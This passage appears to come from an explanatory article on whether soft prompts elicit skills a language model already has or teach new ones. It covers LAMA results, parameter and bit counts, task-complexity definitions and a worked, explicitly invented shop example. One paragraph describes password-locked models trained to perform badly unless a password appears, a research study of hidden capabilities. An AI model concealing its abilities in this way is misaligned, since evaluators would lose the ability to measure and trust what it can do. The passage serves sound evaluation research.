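This control can also underestimate what a prompt learns. AutoPrompt, an earlier method that searches for ordinary tokens instead of vectors, got nothing right on the fully random network. But its prompts made the trained BERT give the most common answer more than 95% of the time for six of the relations. So AutoPrompt could exploit patterns in the training facts, but only through a network that responded to its prompts.

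Zhong and colleagues therefore divided the test by fact. They called a fact easy if Naive Bayes or a fully trained BERT that had started from random weights or random embeddings could predict it from the training facts. Here are the accuracies in per cent:

| Prompt | All facts | Easy facts (10,546) | Hard facts (23,493) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 31.1 | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| Paraphrases chosen with training data | 34.1 | 47.0 | 25.6 |
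| AutoPrompt | 42.2 | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| Learned vectors | 48.6 | 75.6 | 33.0 |

Learned vectors scored 34 points higher than handwritten prompts on the easy facts and 9 points higher on the hard ones. The gain on hard facts is better evidence that BERT knew more than the handwritten prompts showed. It isn't proof, because a pattern that the three simple methods missed might also predict some hard facts. BERT may also have known some of the easy facts, since the handwritten prompts got 41.5% of them right without using any training facts.

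### Counting parameters

If a model already has a skill, a very small change should be enough to bring it out. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measures this by training varying numbers of randomly chosen parameters. Training the first 10 to 100 closed up to half of the gap in score between the original model and the fully fine-tuned one, and closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands. The relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap closed follows a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off.

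At 32 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 3,200 bits, so it is implausible that they store a complex skill. But if a model solves problems correctly and writes its answers in a form the test doesn't accept, a few parameters can correct the format and close most of the gap in test scores. The experiment then measures how easily the model learns to present its answers, which may not be the skill of interest.

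A small parameter count also needs to be compared with results from an untrained network. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues found that an untrained network can learn to read digits with 750 adjustable numbers. Some tasks are so easy to learn that a small change is enough whether or not the model knew anything beforehand. The paper itself describes its results only as a potential way to distinguish elicitation from teaching.

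### Counting bits

Donoway and colleagues count the information that training takes from the labels, using a quantity called excess description length. As the model sees each training example for the first time, one records its loss before updating it. In bits, this loss is the length of the code needed to tell someone the correct label, if both of you have the same model. One adds up these costs and subtracts what the labels of equally many new examples would cost with the finished model:

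excess description length = total first-pass loss − n × final test loss

where n is the number of training examples. Suppose a model with the skill pays 1 bit for the first label, 0.5 for the second and 0.1 for every later one, and its final test loss is also 0.1. Ten labels cost 2.3 bits, and subtracting 10 × 0.1 leaves 1.3. With 100 labels, the total is still 1.3, so the amount per example falls from 0.13 to 0.013.

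Now suppose another model has to learn the skill. Encoding each of the first 500 labels takes 1 bit, and until then a new example would also take 1 bit, so after 100 labels the excess description length is zero. After 500 labels the model suddenly learns the skill, and each label takes 0.2 bits. The first 1,000 labels take 600 bits in total, and subtracting 1,000 × 0.2 leaves 400, or 0.4 per example, up from zero. Donoway and colleagues propose using this difference in shape to tell the two cases apart. The same calculation should work for a soft prompt, with the prompt's numbers as the trainable parameters.

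Experiments support the distinction. *Bits That Count* reports that elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to do comparably well, across tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Donoway and colleagues also taught a model multiplication before measuring how much information it needed for a related task, and this reduced the amount by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is strong evidence because the researchers changed the model's prior knowledge themselves and the measure changed as predicted.

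When each example gets its own independent random label, the excess description length is near zero because memorising the labels doesn't help with new examples, so the measure doesn't count memorisation as a skill. Hewitt and Liang instead give each word an arbitrary part of speech that stays the same in new sentences. Learning these assignments lowers the test loss, so the measure should count what the model learned.

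The measure also depends on the training method. A badly chosen step size can make a model slow to show a skill it already has, which raises the total number of bits counted in the first pass. Learning the answer format can distort the early part of the curve, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. A small total doesn't by itself show that the model already had the skill, because an easy task takes few bits to learn from scratch.

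A definition by Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, deals with easy tasks directly. They define the complexity of a task, at a given level of performance, as the length of the shortest program that reaches it. The information a model contains about the task is then

complexity without the model − complexity with the model.

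An easy task has a short program with or without the model, so the difference in length is small. For a hard task, a short program that uses the model means the model contains most of what is needed. Such a program can be a compressed prompt, a compressed set of training examples with instructions to train on them, or a set of changes to the weights.

A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) with access to Olmo3-32B solved 72.2% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Without adaptation, none of the three pretrained models in the study solved more than 29.6%. On the smaller Olmo3-7B, the best program of any length reached 67.6% with the pretrained weights and 1.1% with random ones. It is very hard to see how 545 bytes could contain both English and arithmetic, so this is good evidence that the program elicited knowledge the model already had.

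However, nobody can compute the true complexity of a task. Vergara-Browne and colleagues can only report the shortest programs they found, so the true complexity may be lower, and failing to find a short program doesn't show that a model lacks information. They also can't estimate how complex a task would be without the model well enough to calculate how much the model reduces that complexity.

Their results also suggest that "did the model have the skill?" is too simple a question. The pretrained SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights, needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best score on GSM8K, but much shorter programs gave large gains. A short prompt might elicit most of a skill, while the last few points of the score require much new learning.

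A 20-vector soft prompt, stored in full, would count as a program of 1.3 million bits, about 300 times as long as the one for Olmo3-32B. If the prompt was trained on 100 labelled texts, a shorter program could store the texts and labels and repeat the training. At 25 tokens per text and 4 bits per token, the texts would take 10,000 bits and the labels 100. Donoway and colleagues leave the texts out of their count, so their measure and one that includes the texts can give very different figures for the same prompt.

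### Using other models and other words

Another test keeps the training data fixed and changes the model. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Instruct on 29 worked solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek R1. The version with 32 billion weights recovered substantial reasoning performance, but those with 1.5 and 7 billion gained little or got worse. Training on the solutions is therefore not enough to give every model the skill. The larger model may have had it already, or it may just learn more from the same examples. The 29 solutions also contain much more information than 29 yes-or-no labels, since each may be thousands of tokens long.

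Another test is to try to turn the prompt into words. If a short, readable instruction works as well as the learned vectors, the vectors probably contained little more than an instruction. In the experiments on locating objects, the researchers replaced each learned vector with the nearest text token or piece of an image, and they report that this kept most of the improvement. Specifying three tokens from a vocabulary as large as Llama's takes only 51 bits, so where text tokens were enough, elicitation is by far the best explanation.

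They had less success with full sentences. They asked the model to describe the objects with the soft prompt in place, then condensed the descriptions into an instruction. The instruction scored 12.5 without any learned vectors, compared with 14.7 for the prompts it came from. But the same procedure without the soft prompt produced an instruction that scored 12.2. The soft prompt improved the instruction on ten collections and made it worse on the other ten.

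*Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) instead trains a separate language model to translate soft prompts into text. The researchers report fluent descriptions that agree substantially with the real tasks. A correct description states what a prompt is for, but we still have to give it to the original model to see whether it is enough for the model to do the task. If it isn't, the soft prompt may have contained new knowledge, or the translation may have lost something.

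### Why a failed prompt shows little

In their work on locating objects, the researchers also conclude from failed prompts that Qwen3-VL lacked the knowledge needed for the medical images. Soft prompts scored 0.0 on these images and LoRA 0.7, while Grounding DINO, a specialised detector, scored 35.3 after fine-tuning on the same ten images per collection. The researchers recommend drawing the same conclusion whenever a few quick attempts with soft prompts don't raise the score.

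But Grounding DINO itself had scored only 0.4 on the medical images before fine-tuning. This undermines one of the paper's two inferences, depending on whether the model already had the skill. If it did, a near-zero score doesn't show that knowledge is absent. If it didn't, ten images per collection were enough to teach it, so success with so few images doesn't show that a model already had the knowledge.

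Its experiments with a robot are another reason for caution. The frozen control model moved an object from a counter to a cabinet in 5% of attempts. A soft prompt before the vision-and-language part lowered this to 1.7%, and changing the prompt's length or training didn't reliably help. Adding more vectors at the input of the part that produces the movements raised success to 23.3%. The first prompt therefore failed at least partly because of where its vectors were placed, and its failure didn't show that the model lacked the knowledge. On a third task, opening a drawer, the same kind of prompt lowered success from 30% to 21.7%, so a prompt can even hide a skill that the model shows without it.

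The search for a prompt can also fail when a good one exists. For the two LAMA relations about capital cities, handwritten prompts gave 68.0% accuracy. When Zhong and colleagues started gradient descent from those same words, accuracy fell to 59.6%. Some behaviours may also be out of reach for any soft prompt, as the work on attention heads showed, even though a change to the weights would bring them out easily.

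Recall of facts is especially sensitive to how the question is worded. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) reports that models hold more facts than even the best single wording reveals. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) therefore distinguishes between encoding a fact and knowing it. A model has encoded a fact if it can reproduce it in at least one suitable context, such as the text that originally preceded it. It knows the fact only if it can also answer reliably across different phrasings and when the question is reversed. A failed prompt can show at most that the model doesn't know the fact in this stricter sense.

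Failure to elicit a skill is stronger evidence that the model lacks it if the method has a record of finding skills that are present. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) trained models to perform badly unless the input contained a password, then tried to recover their skills without it. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, recovery took a few hundred examples. This fits the bit count, since a four-way choice supplies at most 2 bits and a long answer can supply hundreds.

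Suppose we think a model is equally likely to have a skill or lack it, and our method never succeeds when the skill is absent. If the method finds existing skills 95% of the time, a failure lowers the probability that the model has the skill to about 5%. If it finds them only 30% of the time, the probability is still 41%. We would need to test soft prompts on hidden skills of the relevant kind to know which success rate is closer to theirs. Good results on one kind of skill may not carry over to another, as the code-writing task in *The Elicitation Game* showed.

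### One result under all the tests

Imagine that a shop wants to find customer reviews that report a dangerous fault. It trains a 20-vector soft prompt on 100 labelled reviews, using a frozen language model with 4,096-number vectors. The shop then runs the following tests on 1,000 new reviews, of which 60% report no danger. (All the results are invented.)

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Written question: "Is this review serious?" | 63% correct |
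| Soft prompt | 92% correct |
| Word-counting classifier trained on the same labels | 71% correct |
| Soft prompt on the same model with random weights | 60% correct |
| Soft prompt on a control task | 66% correct |
| Excess description length | 25 bits |
| Written question: "Does this review describe a fault that could injure someone?" | 89% correct |

We can't tell from the rise from 63% to 92% why the prompt works. The word-counting classifier, which learns from the labels alone, scores about 11 points higher than always giving the most common answer, by using words such as "smoke" or "burned". Such simple counting therefore can't explain the whole rise, though the data could still contain a more subtle pattern.

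The random network did no better than always answering "no danger". So the soft prompt needed something from the model's earlier training, though perhaps only an ability to recognise words. A good prompt for the random network may also exist that gradient descent didn't find. Removing the model altogether would be uninformative here, because the prompt is the same for every review and can't classify anything by itself.

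For the control task, the shop sorted the reviews into 20 kinds of product and tossed a coin for each kind. If kettles got "yes", every kettle review counted as "yes". The rule takes 20 bits to specify, and the 100 training reviews included five of each kind. The prompt scored 66%, about a third of the way from guessing to a perfect score. The same training did poorly at teaching the model an arbitrary rule of modest size, so it is less likely to have taught the model to recognise danger from scratch. But 20 separate coin tosses may be harder to learn than one general rule, so this is only moderate evidence.

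The excess description length is the first-pass cost of 55 bits minus the final test loss of 0.3 bits per review over 100 reviews: 55 − 100 × 0.3 = 25 bits. That is very little information for a skill that involves kettles, ladders and children's toys. The number of bits per trained parameter is uninformative here, though, because with so few labels it would be low whether the prompt had elicited the skill or taught it. Donoway and colleagues found that methods with few trainable parameters start to fall behind full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for elicitation and 1 or more for teaching. The prompt has 81,920 parameters, so even 100 bits would come to 0.0012 bits per parameter.

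The second written question is the best evidence of prior knowledge. It contains no labelled reviews, and its writer only had to say what the shop wanted. If the shop tried 16 wordings on the test reviews and kept the best, that choice added at most 4 bits of information. The model must therefore already have been able to identify faults that could injure someone, and the first question was too vague. The soft prompt's further three points may come from learning something new, such as whether the shop counts a leaking battery as dangerous.

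Suppose instead that the control score had been 95% and no written question had scored above 65%. The soft prompt's 92% would be just as useful to the shop, but it would no longer be good evidence that the model could already recognise dangerous faults. The soft prompt could have learned the rule from the labels, relying only on the model's general ability to read reviews. The written questions' low scores wouldn't prove this, because a wording that nobody tried might have worked.
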